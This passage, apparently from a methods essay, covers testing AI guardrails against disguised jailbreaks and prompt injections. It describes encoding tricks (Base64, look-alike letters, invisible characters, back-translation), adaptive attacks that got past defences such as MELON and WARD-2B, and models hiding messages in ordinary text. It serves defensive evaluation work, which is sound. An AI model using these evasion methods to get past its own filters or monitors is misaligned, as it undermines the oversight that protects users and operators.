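In 2018, PAN's verifiers were independent of the obfuscators, but the obfuscators were not independent of the verifiers. PAN gave the obfuscator developers the code of four verifiers, so they could adapt their disguises to it. The verifiers came from contests held before PAN's first obfuscation task, so nobody could have tuned them to the seven obfuscators, and Potthast and colleagues note that the verifiers take no measures against disguise. PAN's *Obfuscation Evaluation 2018* (2018) describes a third role, in which participants wrote performance measures for other people's obfuscators.

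The later contests are closer to an independent suite. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a "builder-breaker" arrangement in which PAN's participants build detectors and ELOQUENT's participants supply texts intended to fool them. The researchers tested 43 detectors on 70 variants of the test data. The hardest variants had very short texts or texts in unexpected languages, closely followed by variants with Unicode disguises such as look-alike letters.

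For the following year's contest, PAN warned detector builders in *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* (2025) to expect "new models or unknown obfuscations". Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* that the organisers made seven obfuscations, such as instructing a model to write like a seven-year-old or running its text through DIPPER, an existing paraphrasing program. The ELOQUENT teams contributed others, including translation into another language and back.

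Separate teams can still use the same transform. The winning detector had trained on text with look-alike letters, and one ELOQUENT team submitted a dataset with the same kind of disguise. Both teams could have chosen it without any contact, because Unicode disguises had been among the hardest the year before. An overlap table would have marked the dataset as overlapping with the winner's training data, although the disguise was new to some of the other detectors. On average, the detectors missed 42.8% of the dataset's texts.

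The winner averaged 0.989 out of 1, with every subset of the test data counted equally, but it missed 42% of the texts paraphrased with DIPPER. The organisers' other six obfuscations did not affect it. Bevendorff and colleagues advise caution about the DIPPER result because the program often produced damaged text. Even so, anyone choosing a detector would want to know about a possible weakness that isn't visible in the average.

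One ELOQUENT team's results also show why a single outside author is not enough. Across the team's four datasets, the share of texts that detectors missed ranged from 8.1% for writing in assumed personas to 60.9% for back-translation. A tester who had asked that team for only one disguise could have judged the detectors excellent or nearly useless, depending on the disguise.

Outside authors are also hard to find. Only three of the 35 teams that registered for the ELOQUENT side in 2024 took part, and only five of the 49 that registered in 2025 did. The organisers had to write many of the disguises themselves, and a company that invites volunteers to attack its guardrail should be ready to do the same.

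Predicting which held-back material will be hard is difficult. The organisers kept texts from OpenAI's o1 model out of the 2025 training data because detectors trained on other models had struggled with them in an earlier study. In 2025, the o1 texts were not particularly hard to detect, even for a detector identical to one in that study. This supports choosing the sealed families at random rather than by apparent difficulty.

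### Sealed and published suites

Keeping a suite private prevents developers from tuning a defence to it, but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the disguised texts are legible, the labels correct and the scores properly calculated. An earlier draft of the 2025 overview, for example, gave much worse scores for every detector because of a calculation error on the ELOQUENT data, which the organisers later corrected.

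A published suite is easier to check and reuse. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) built *PIArena*, an open platform for testing defences against prompt injection. It has separate modules for datasets, attacks, defences and scoring, so anyone can run a new defence against the same attacks as earlier ones. They used it to test leading defences and found that these often work on some tasks and fail on others. The drawback of publishing a suite is that anyone can also train on its data, deliberately or not, as happened to Górski and colleagues.

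Hiding the test texts is not enough if the transforms are public. RAID's payloads are sealed because its official test set is hidden, but its training data contain the same twelve families of attack. Mady and colleagues could therefore write a normaliser for look-alike letters and invisible spaces without seeing the hidden texts.

Repeated use also makes a sealed test less independent. Mady and colleagues submitted all eight versions of their detector to the hidden test and used the results to choose the best one. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 96.57% of AI-written texts, and the runner-up caught 94.72%. The benchmark is so large that luck probably explains little of that difference. With only twelve sealed families, though, developers who learn which ones their guardrail missed know exactly where to work next.

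Reporting results by family conflicts with keeping the suite secret, but a team can publish the results under code letters at first and name the families later. Testing a hosted guardrail can also compromise secrecy, because every test prompt passes through the provider's servers and may end up in its logs, where the guardrail's developers could see it.

Three arrangements offer a compromise between secrecy and checking:

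- **Delayed release.** The team seals the suite, runs the test and publishes the files some months later. Before the run, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. Outsiders can later confirm that the released suite is the one the team used. PAN follows a looser version of this. PAN (2025) published the training data in March with a warning about surprises in the test, and the overview made data and code available with the results.
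- **Rotation.** In each round, the team publishes some sealed families and replaces them with new ones. This keeps part of the suite fresh, but it makes scores from different years hard to compare. The remedy is to run old defences on the new suite. PAN can do this because it keeps submitted software in working order, which is how verifiers from 2013 could face obfuscators from 2018. The supply of new families is a tighter limit, since a suite that retires four a year needs four truly different replacements.
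- **Third-party custody.** An outside organisation holds the suite and runs the defence itself. Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of PAN 2026*, describe a contest in which software adds a hidden watermark to a text, the organisers apply unknown obfuscations, and the software then has to find the watermark. It runs on the organisers' computers in a sandbox that keeps nothing between the two steps, so no information can pass from one to the other.

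Custody requires developers to hand over working software, which a company may refuse to do. Another 2026 PAN task, on detecting unsafe reasoning, lets participants run their systems on their own computers and submit only the outputs. They can use large models and outside services, but they also receive the test texts, which a sealed suite of disguises is meant to prevent. Delayed release with a hash requires almost no resources and is probably the best choice for a small team.

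### A plan for a team that writes both sides

Suppose a small company is building an English-language guardrail for a customer-service chatbot. One employee writes the defence and another writes the obfuscator. A third, the keeper, works on a different product and can spare a few hours a week to look after the sealed files.

| Week | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three | Write the threat model and content policy. Agree that a family counts as caught if the guardrail flags at least 90 of 100 attacks. Stop discussing disguises with one another. |
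| 1 | Obfuscator's author | List 30 candidate families from sources outside the project and send the list only to the keeper. |
| 1 | Keeper | Draw 18 families by lot. Collect two separate sets of payloads, each with 100 harmful and 100 benign requests. |
| 2–3 | Obfuscator's author | Write the 18 transforms in a private repository, record the origin of every table and library, and check that the disguised texts remain usable. |
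| 2–3 | Defence's author | Build the normaliser and detector without seeing the list. |
| 4 | Keeper | Assign six families to development and 12 to the sealed group by lot. Disguise one payload set with each group, making 1,200 development texts and 2,400 sealed ones. Publish a hash of the sealed files. |
| 4–6 | Defence's author | Improve the guardrail with the development group. Set the threshold on benign messages from real customers. |
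| 7 | Defence's author | Freeze the code, model, threshold and seeds, and give the keeper a copy. |
| 7 | Keeper | Run the sealed group once on a computer the defence's author cannot access, and save every output. |
| 8 | All three | Compare the two sides, fill in the overlap table and publish results for each family. Set a date for releasing the sealed files. |

This gives the company separate code and separately chosen tables, but the two programmers are not fully independent, because they probably discussed disguises before the project began. The company should disclose this and expect the defence to handle some of the sealed families already.

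Suppose the guardrail catches nine of the 12 sealed families and misses 25%. Even if the 12 were a random sample of what attackers use, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be 53%. If the overlap table shows that the defence already had decoders for four of the nine, the guardrail caught only five of the eight unfamiliar families. The company should put the five-of-eight result first in its report.

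## Checking that a disguised attack still works, and scoring it fairly

A matched suite is too easy for a guardrail because the guardrail can undo every disguise in it. A suite can also be too easy because some transforms damage requests so badly that even the target model can't read them. Those attacks fail whatever the guardrail does, but they still lower the attack success rate and make the defence look better than it is. Sealing the suite and freezing the defence don't prevent this.

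Unreadable disguises distort recall in the other direction. A guardrail that lets the garbled text through is scored as missing an attack, even though the text could not have done any harm.

### Failures that look like safety

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) measures how often models fail to understand a disguised request. The study takes 300 harmful requests, rewrites each in six ways, and sends all the versions to five small open models without a guardrail. It sorts the responses into four categories instead of the usual two. The table gives the results for the plain requests and three of the disguises, with 1,500 responses in each column.

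| Category | What the model does | Plain | Invisible characters | Leetspeak and emojis | Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | Understands the request and gives usable help | 22.9% | 17.2% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| Safe response | Understands the request and gives no usable help | 76.9% | 82.1% | 60.4% | 32.9% |
| Comprehension failure | Misreads the request | 0.3% | 0.7% | 36.5% | 65.6% |
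| Indeterminate | Returns something empty, garbled or cut off | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

If you count only harmful compliance, these models look almost perfectly safe against Base64, but mostly because they fail to understand the requests. Of the 343 requests they had complied with in plain text, 299 led to comprehension failures in Base64 and only 34 to safe responses. Mistral 7B, for example, answered a Base64 request about attacking a database with a recipe for tomato sauce. It complied with 91% of the plain requests and none of the Base64 ones, so a guardrail in front of it would appear to stop every Base64 attack even if the guardrail were switched off.

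Safe responses can be hard to distinguish from comprehension failures. A human annotator checked 29 responses labelled as comprehension failures on the hardest disguises, confirmed 19 and judged 6 to be safe responses. Short refusals count as safe, although a model can refuse a text it hasn't understood. Even if a third of the 299 labels were wrong, comprehension failures would still explain most of the drop in compliance.

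A sixth model, GPT-OSS 20B, returned empty responses to all 300 Base64 requests. When Maddula reran 46 prompts without a length limit, every response contained text, so the generation settings were the cause. The main results exclude this model, which would have received a perfect score on Base64 if empty responses had counted as refusals.

### Three checks on each disguise

The first check, for reversible transforms, is to decode each disguised text and compare it with the original character by character. The decoder should not come from the defence, because a bug in shared code could cancel itself out. Each of Maddula's Base64 payloads decodes exactly to the original request. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran such a check on all 19 of their encodings in *Unread or Unenforced?*. Rewording and misspelling have no exact inverse, so people have to judge whether the meaning survived. Maddula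 did not test whether people could read the disguised requests, an omission that matters little for Base64 but more for leetspeak.

Exact reversal shows that the information is still in the text, but the target model may be unable to extract it. The second check is a comprehension test that asks the model to decode disguised text. *Unread or Unenforced?* runs this test on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the general-purpose models on which its two guardrails are based. Llama-3.1-8B could decode nothing in 12 of the 19 encodings, and Mistral-7B could decode nothing in 14.

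Zhang and colleagues first scored answers by exact match with the original, but this rejected answers that were almost word for word. Their final rule also accepts an answer with at least 75% character similarity to the original if it contains at least 60% of the important words. The second condition matters because a shared opening phrase can raise similarity to as much as 90% even when the harmful part is missing.

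It is better to run the decoding test on harmless text, because a model that refuses to repeat a harmful request may still have understood it. Harmless text seems to be a fair substitute. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared decoding rates for harmful and harmless requests and found them within two percentage points of each other in 15 of 16 cases.

The harmless sentences should contain details that a model can't guess. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied how models hide messages in ordinary-looking text and recover them. They changed one character in each of 58 hidden messages, and Gemini 3.5 Flash still returned the original message 44 times, presumably because the original word was more likely. "Water the 37 tomatoes at 6:15" is therefore a better test sentence than "Water the tomatoes".

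Comprehension results also go out of date quickly. Tailor and colleagues told three recent commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash) which encoding they were reading. Each recovered at least 86 of 87 messages in Base64 and at least 53 of 56 in hexadecimal. The near-zero compliance that Maddula found on Base64 is therefore weak evidence about these models, which can read the requests and would have to refuse them to produce the same result. The models differed much more on messages hidden in a less obvious pattern. Gemini recovered 157 of 158, GPT 19 and Claude one.

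The third check is to run every transform on every target model with the guardrail off, as an undefended baseline. A model may be able to decode a text without acting on it, as happened with GPT-4o and the Caesar cipher in Rahman and Kim's test. Baselines also don't carry over from one model to another. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tests two ways of writing instructions in invisible characters, on models given tools and hints about the encoding. GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions written the first way and almost none written the second way. Claude Opus followed 48% to 68% of those written the first way and 100% of those written the second way.

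With a baseline, the tester can calculate what share of successful attacks the guardrail prevented:

1 − (success rate with the guardrail ÷ success rate without it)

If a disguise works 60% of the time without the guardrail and 15% with it, the guardrail prevented 75% of the successes. For Mistral 7B and Base64, the calculation is zero divided by zero, which is correctly undefined because there were no successes to prevent.

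A disguise that fails the second or third check should stay in the suite, but its results belong in a separate list. Operators often keep a guardrail when they replace the model behind it, and the next model may read the disguise easily.

### A scorer that can read more than the defence

The scorer needs decoders that the defence lacks, as in Rahman and Kim's test. Otherwise, it will mark a leak as safe when neither the scorer nor the defence can decode it.

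One simple scorer looks for a marker, a harmless string that should appear in the model's output or tool calls only if the attack worked. A transform-aware version checks for the marker in plain text, Base64 and hexadecimal, in reversed order, and with separators between the characters. It always gives the same verdict on the same output and needs no language model as a judge. But Rahman and Kim's normalising guard could recognise these same forms, so this scorer would have missed the ROT13 leaks just as the guard did. It would also miss a marker that is written in look-alike letters, translated, encoded in two ways in succession, or split between two messages.

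A scorer can miss the marker even when it appears in a form on the list. Suppose the marker is "tomato", which is "dG9tYXRv" in Base64. If the model encodes "a tomato" instead, the result is "YSB0b21hdG8=", which doesn't contain the first string, because Base64 processes characters in groups of three and the extra characters shift the groups. Searching for the encoded marker will miss this leak, but decoding the whole string and then searching for "tomato" will find it.

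Any list of forms is likely to be incomplete when the model chooses how to write its output. Tailor and colleagues checked 7,200 texts for hidden messages with a fixed set of extraction procedures, then added six more procedures after reading some of the texts. The new procedures found messages in 706 texts, in patterns the instructions had not specified.

A tester can reduce the problem by scoring the agent's actions where possible. If the agent has no legitimate reason to contact the attacker's server, any message it sends there is suspicious, however it is encoded. The tester can report the number of confirmed leaks as a lower bound and the number of messages to that server as an upper bound.

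The scorer also needs testing. The tester can check that it finds leaks planted in every form in the suite and reports no match when an output is paired with an unrelated marker. Tailor and colleagues ran the second test on 1,500 texts, and their added procedures produced no false matches.

Language models that act as judges have a different weakness. A tested model that can't understand an encoded request often repeats it. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, the judge received 1,500 encoded strings with no other text and labelled every one a refusal. The judge was following its instructions, which count repetition as refusal, but the resulting refusal rate includes requests the model didn't understand as well as those it declined. Zhang and colleagues list 12 faults they found in their own measurements, six of which made the models look safer. They suggest that such faults survive because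 a broken test shows no successful attacks by default, and people don't look for bugs when the result is good.

### Benign text in the same disguises

A detector that flags every encoded text has perfect recall on encoded attacks, so a fair test also needs benign texts in the same disguises. The results below show what those benign texts add. They come from *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, which tests chat models, and *Unread or Unenforced?*, which tests guardrails. The papers share some authors and use the same 100 harmful requests, each paired with a benign one on the same topic. In the disguised versions, Cyrillic look-alikes replace some letters, and a sentence before the request announces the encoding.

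| System | Harmful, plain | Benign, plain | Gap | Harmful, disguised | Benign, disguised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (model) | 92 | 10 | 82 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (model) | 92 | 11 | 81 | 91 | 30 | 61 |
| Llama Guard 3 (guardrail) | 98 | 23 | 75 | 92 | 39 | 53 |
| WildGuard (guardrail) | 99 | 45 | 54 | 75 | 23 | 52 |

The numbers are refusals for the models and blocks for the guardrails, out of 100. The two models' refusals of disguised harmful requests differ by eight points, but Llama-3.1-8B refuses benign requests as often as harmful ones, while Qwen2.5-7B still distinguishes many of them. Llama Guard 3 has much higher recall than WildGuard (92 to 75), but it also blocks more benign requests, so the gap between harmful and benign block rates is almost the same for both guardrails. These false-alarm rates would be too high as estimates for ordinary traffic,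 because each benign request here is close in topic to a harmful one.

The announcement can cause refusals by itself. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues put it in front of benign requests in ordinary letters, Llama-3.1-8B refused 83 of 100, compared with 10 without it. Qwen2.5-7B refused 12, compared with 11. A suite that wraps its disguised texts in a template therefore also needs plain texts in that template, to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the letters. Of 11 papers on disguised attacks that the team checked, only one reports even the simpler control of how often models refused benign text in the same disguise.

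*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which presents Ant Group's guardrail for software agents, offers a way to build the benign half. Language models write each risky text together with a benign one that shares its surface features, so a detector can't separate the two by vocabulary or format. The larger of its two purpose-built benchmarks has 29,474 risky and 33,957 benign user requests, so a detector that flagged every request would get an F1 of only 0.63.

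The pairing is inadequate for a suite of disguises. The pipeline calls for shared surface features but doesn't explicitly require both texts to use the same encoding. It also filters risky and benign examples separately, so one half of a pair can survive without the other. A tester can fix both problems by writing the pair in plain text, checking the labels, and then applying the same transform to both halves. In the tomato benchmark, "Slice the tomatoes" could be the benign partner of "Water the tomatoes". In Base64 the two are "U2xpY2UgdGhlIHRvbWF0b2Vz" and "V2F0ZXIgdGhlIHRvbWF0b2Vz", which have the same last 16 characters. A detector that flags text because it looks like Base64 will flag both.

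### Separating the guardrail's refusals from the model's

If a disguised attack reaches a model that can read it, the model itself may refuse. Benchmarks that report only the final refusal rate credit those refusals to the guardrail too. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) separated guardrail blocks from model refusals by counting how often the guardrail's fixed refusal message appeared. A block replaces the model's answer, so no response can count as both.

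One test placed WildGuard in front of two models that accept text and images, and disguised 100 harmful requests in each of two ways, as code to complete or as formal logic. The share of all refusals that came from WildGuard depended on what the test let it read.

| What the guardrail reads | Blocks per 100 | Model refusals per 100 | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
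| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, before disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

In the first setting, WildGuard can't find the request because it can't read images. The last setting is impossible in real use, since a guardrail that received the original request would face no disguise. In the earlier formula, this setting corresponds to giving the guardrail a normaliser with a coverage of 1.

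Even a fairly calculated share doesn't show how much the guardrail helped, because the model might have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. Checking this requires the undefended run again. For one model and the code disguise, the study reports 28 blocks and 34 model refusals. The table also splits the 28 blocks by what the model would have done without the guardrail, using invented numbers.

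| | Model refuses by itself | Model does not refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail blocks | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| Guardrail lets through | 34 | 38 | 72 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

The defended system refuses 62 requests, and the guardrail blocks 28 of them, a 45% share. But the model alone would have refused 52, so the guardrail added only 10 refusals. This model would have refused the other 18 blocked requests anyway, although blocking them might matter with a less cautious model. If the model would have refused all 28, the guardrail's share would still be 45%, but it would have added no refusals.

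The study's baselines suggest that many blocks were redundant. In this case, attack success was 57% without the guardrail and 48% with it, so 28 blocks were associated with only nine fewer successes. (The 48% is higher than the 38 unrefused requests in the table because separate judges score refusal and harm, and some responses counted as both refused and harmful.) When the guardrail received the original requests, attack success fell to 1%, which raised the apparent benefit from nine points to 56.

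A tester can make this mistake without noticing. Zhang and colleagues found that a widely used image-jailbreak benchmark stores the original request and the attacker's version side by side, without labeling which is which. They did not find another published score that the mix-up had inflated, so it is a known risk but not known to be widespread. A tester can easily rule it out by logging the exact text that reaches the guardrail and comparing it with the obfuscator's output.

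## Should the attack side know the defence?

An independent suite keeps its testers away from the guardrail's code and its list of disguises. Attackers follow no such rule, which leads to an obvious objection:

1. Real attackers can study a defence. They can read its documentation or code, or send it texts and see which ones it blocks.
2. A defence is only as robust as the best attack they can find.
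3. Nobody studies the defence when making an independent suite.
4. An independent suite therefore overstates robustness.

The argument that the attack side should know the defence is sound for claims about determined attackers. It matters less to an operator who wants to know how a guardrail will handle the disguised inputs people already send, since many of those people have probably never looked at the guardrail.

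### Roots in cryptography and image recognition

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies this principle to defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier mislabel them. It allows a defender to keep some information secret if that information is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. A normaliser's list of decoders meets neither condition, because replacing it means rewriting the normaliser, and an attacker can work out much of it by sending the same request in several encodings.

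Ordinary tests also miss rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker can search for one. Carlini and colleagues conclude that tests with non-adaptive attacks have very limited value, and they see no justification for studying attackers who don't know about the defence.

That goes too far for guardrails, which also have to deal with people who paste in a disguise they found online. But the same paper warns that testing a defence only with the attacks used to train it will probably overestimate its robustness, which is the reason not to rely on a matched suite. Keeping testers away from the code does not conflict with Kerckhoffs's principle that a defence must not depend on secrecy, because the secrecy here only stops the test from copying the defence.

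Giving testers full knowledge of a defence doesn't guarantee a strong test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 published defences, nearly all of which had already faced adaptive attacks from their own developers. Tramèr's team read each paper and its source code for likely weak points, and got past all 13 defences. A common mistake in the developers' tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

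Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) soon challenged this with a tool that assembles an attack for each defence. The study tested the tool on 24 defences and compared it with a strong, fixed set of attacks. The tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples for ten of the models, and its attacks were similar or stronger for the rest. A good fixed set can therefore come close to a tailored attack in some cases, but a tester has to run both to know which.

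### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Defences for language models have done badly in similar tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of them, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. Three add wording to the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four are separate detectors, and two rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

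For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to succeed. In the automated methods, a program repeatedly proposes attack texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the best ones to write the next batch. More than 500 people also tried to beat the defences by hand in an online contest. The team manually checked the attacks scored as successful to rule out scoring errors.

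Attack success changed most for two of the prompting defences. Spotlighting marks the outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. Attack success against them was as low as 1% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, but above 95% for both under adaptive search. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, it rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Search also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard.

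These results show that attackers can beat the defences, but not how often they do in practice. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed large computing resources, and they gave the search each detector's confidence score, which an operator may not reveal. None of the 12 defences is built around a normaliser, so the study doesn't measure how adaptive attackers would disguise their text. It does suggest that they might not need to, because many of the texts that got past the detectors contained nothing obviously harmful, and a decoder can't help with a request already in plain language.

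An adaptive attacker can use knowledge of how the defence works and feedback from trying attacks on it. Results for MELON, one of the 12 defences, give some idea of how much each helps. MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden, harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions. Search that relied on feedback alone succeeded 76% of the time, so MELON would have had a serious weakness even if its design had been kept secret. When the attackers also knew how MELON worked, the success rate rose to 95%.

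Even very limited feedback can be enough for an attacker to get past a defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that observes only whether its injections succeed and revises them for six rounds. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeeded. Attack success rates against PIGuard are therefore 0%, 28% and 71% in different tests. The agents differed as well as the attacks, so search strength doesn't explain the whole range. Still, an adaptive score means little without a description of what the attacker knew, what feedback it received and how many attempts it had.

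### An adaptive attack that did worse

Progent, a defence for software agents, has produced a different pattern. It checks each action the agent proposes against rules that a language model writes and updates, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three groups of AgentDojo tasks, using Qwen2.5-7B both as the agent and to write the rules. The paper's handwritten adaptive attack presents the malicious action as a harmless, approved step, so that the model will change the rules to allow it. The table shows attack success, averaged over three runs.

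| Tasks | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace messaging) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Mean** | **25.8%** | **4.2%** | **2.6%** |

The workspace tasks don't test Progent, because the agent ignored the injections even without it. Without these tasks, the means are about 39%, 6% and 4%, so the pattern stays the same.

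Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the gentler wording meant for the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. They acknowledge that the 2.6% may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They list other limitations, including a weak agent, only eight user tasks per group, a single attack template, no attack that uses the model's internals, and no peer review.

The study also lacks a run of the adaptive attack without Progent. Progent cut the standard attack's success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, a reduction of 84%. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time against Progent. If it would have succeeded only 10% of the time against the undefended agent, the reduction would be just 74%, and the adaptive attack would have been better at getting past Progent despite its lower success rate.

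Ma and colleagues provide a second and somewhat stronger test. Their automated attack succeeded against Progent 7.7% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 8.2% for the fixed attack, and less often with four other agents. Progent probably resists this kind of attack because rewording an injection does not change which actions the rules allow. But Progent can also stop agents from doing almost anything, which makes them easy to protect. On a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, agents under Progent completed fewer than 7% of their ordinary tasks, compared with 37% to 47% without a defence.

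### Fixed, adaptive and transferred attacks

Few studies measure how much less effective a defence is against both unfamiliar attacks and attacks adapted to it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It tests web-browsing agents with pop-ups that try to make them download a file, sign in or grant a permission on an attacker's page.

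The evaluation used three sets of pages. The first comes from an older benchmark, VPI-Bench, whose pop-ups are openly malicious. The second is a new fixed set with ordinary-looking pop-ups and a dangerous link that is invisible in a screenshot. For the third, a language model revised each new page for up to ten rounds, using a description of the defence and feedback from it. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against an agent that works from screenshots.

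| Defence | How it works | Older pages | New fixed pages | Adaptive pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 82.7% | 92.0% | n/a |
| WARD-2B | A model classifies the page as safe or malicious | 0.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | Checks the screenshot's visual complexity and wording | 17.3% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | Checks whether each action fits the user's task | 32.7% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
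| In-Context Defense | Shows the agent examples of cautious reasoning | 0.0% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

WARD-2B and SnapGuard both end up with high attack success rates against them, but for different reasons. WARD-2B stopped every older attack but almost none of the new fixed ones, so adaptation could add little. SnapGuard handled the new fixed attacks fairly well, and most of its failures came from adaptation. Comparing only the older attacks with the adaptive ones would make it look as if adaptation had defeated both.

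WARD and VPI-Bench share a first author and several other authors. An overlap audit should record this connection, though it doesn't prove that the older pages influenced the detector's design. The comparison between older and newer pages is also inexact, because the older figures cover only 52 pages with a download button and count the agent's first click, while the newer ones cover all three types of attack.

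The new fixed pages are not fully independent of the defences, because the researchers hid the links partly to test defences that see only screenshots, but they did not tune the pages to any one defence. SnapGuard's fairly good result on them may be partly accidental. Nearly all its alarms came from the visual-complexity check, and with the other type of agent tested, which also reads page elements, plain borders in the screenshots were enough to trigger it. An adaptive attack is good at exposing protection that depends on such a detail.

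Zhang and colleagues then reused successful adaptive pages on agents built on two other models, keeping the defence the same and doing no further search. Average success ranged from 83.9% to 94.7%, depending on the model and the type of agent. These figures somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because they include only pages that had already worked in at least two of three runs on the original agent. Even so, they strengthen the objection's first premise, since an attacker doesn't have to study a defence if someone else has done so and shared the results.

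### Copying the list and searching for gaps

A tester who knows the defence can make a test too easy by copying its list of obfuscators, as happens in tests with shared obfuscators, or harder by searching for obfuscators the list leaves out. The objection to shared obfuscators is therefore compatible with the view, held by critics of independent suites, that testers should know the defence.

Imagine two testers who read the same normaliser's code. The first includes only the encodings it can decode. The second includes only ones it can't, after checking that the target model understands them. In the earlier example, the normaliser restored 60% of real disguised attacks (*c* = 0.6), and the detector caught 95% of restored attacks (*d* = 0.95) and 20% of the rest (*u* = 0.20). True recall was 0.65. The first tester's suite reports *d*, or 0.95, which is 0.30 too high. The second tester's reports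 *u*, or 0.20, and its error is

*u* − [*cd* + (1 − *c*)*u*] = −*c*(*d* − *u*) = −0.45

If the claim is about ordinary attackers, both suites have evaluation leakage under the definition used so far. If the claim is about attackers who have read the code, the second suite is appropriate. The first is still wrong, because an attacker who had read the list of decoders would not use only the disguises on it. A sensible rule is to give testers the information that the attacker in the claim would have and let them use it as that attacker would.

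Reading the defence's code doesn't guarantee a hard test. Rahman and Kim knew which encodings their guard couldn't read, but two of the three they chose never worked even without the guard. Reading the code can also narrow a tester's attention. Someone who sees a Base64 decoder may think of Base32 and never try rewording the request, which a tester who hadn't seen the code might have included from the start.

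### Three scores

A developer should therefore report three scores separately:

- **The matched score** uses transforms that the defence was built to handle. It serves as a regression test for the decoders.
- **The independent score** uses transforms that people chose without seeing the defence. It estimates how well the guardrail handles disguises its developers did not plan for.
- **The adaptive score** uses attacks that someone designed or searched for in order to beat this guardrail. It estimates what protection is left once an attacker has studied it.

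All three should use the same frozen guardrail, target model and kinds of request, and every attack should also be run without the guardrail. Each score can then be the share of attacks that succeed without the guardrail but fail with it. The false-positive rate should be reported with the scores. The combinations below are invented.

| Matched | Independent | Adaptive | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
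| 95% | 90% | 85% | The guardrail depends little on its list, and studying it gives this attacker little help. |
| 95% | 55% | 50% | The guardrail handles the disguises on its list and few others. An attacker hardly needs to study it. |
| 95% | 90% | 20% | The guardrail copes with disguises that outsiders tend to choose but has gaps that a determined attacker can find. |
| 75% | 90% | 60% | A decoder has a bug, or the detector catches text more easily when the normaliser leaves it alone. |
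| 95% | 65% | 80% | The adaptive search is probably weak. |

The gap between the matched and independent scores roughly measures how much the defence relies on its list. It can also reflect a difference in difficulty, and only a crossed design can separate the two effects. The gap between the independent and adaptive scores measures how much an attacker gains from knowledge and feedback, at least with the search the tester used. The two gaps need different fixes. Adding decoders may help in the second row of the table, but in the third row the attacker may just move to another weakness.

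An adaptive score can't replace the other two. It shows that an attacker got through, but not whether an ordinary disguise would have worked too. It is also a poor basis for comparing products, because each guardrail faces different attacks and the search may suit some guardrails better than others. Nasr and colleagues caution that their figures aren't necessarily comparable across defences. The adaptive score is also the hardest to obtain from public benchmarks. Geng and colleagues list eight earlier prompt-injection benchmarks and classify the attacks in all of them as static.

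Different people should produce the independent and adaptive attacks, so that the independent testers don't learn about the guardrail. If the developers then train on the successful attacks, those attacks become part of the matched suite. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned WARD-2B on their attack pages, attack success on the fixed pages fell from 91.5% to 0% for the screenshot-based agent. The retrained detector also flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups on similar pages, up from 1.1%. A new adaptive score would require a new search for attacks against the retrained detector.

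### When the expected order fails

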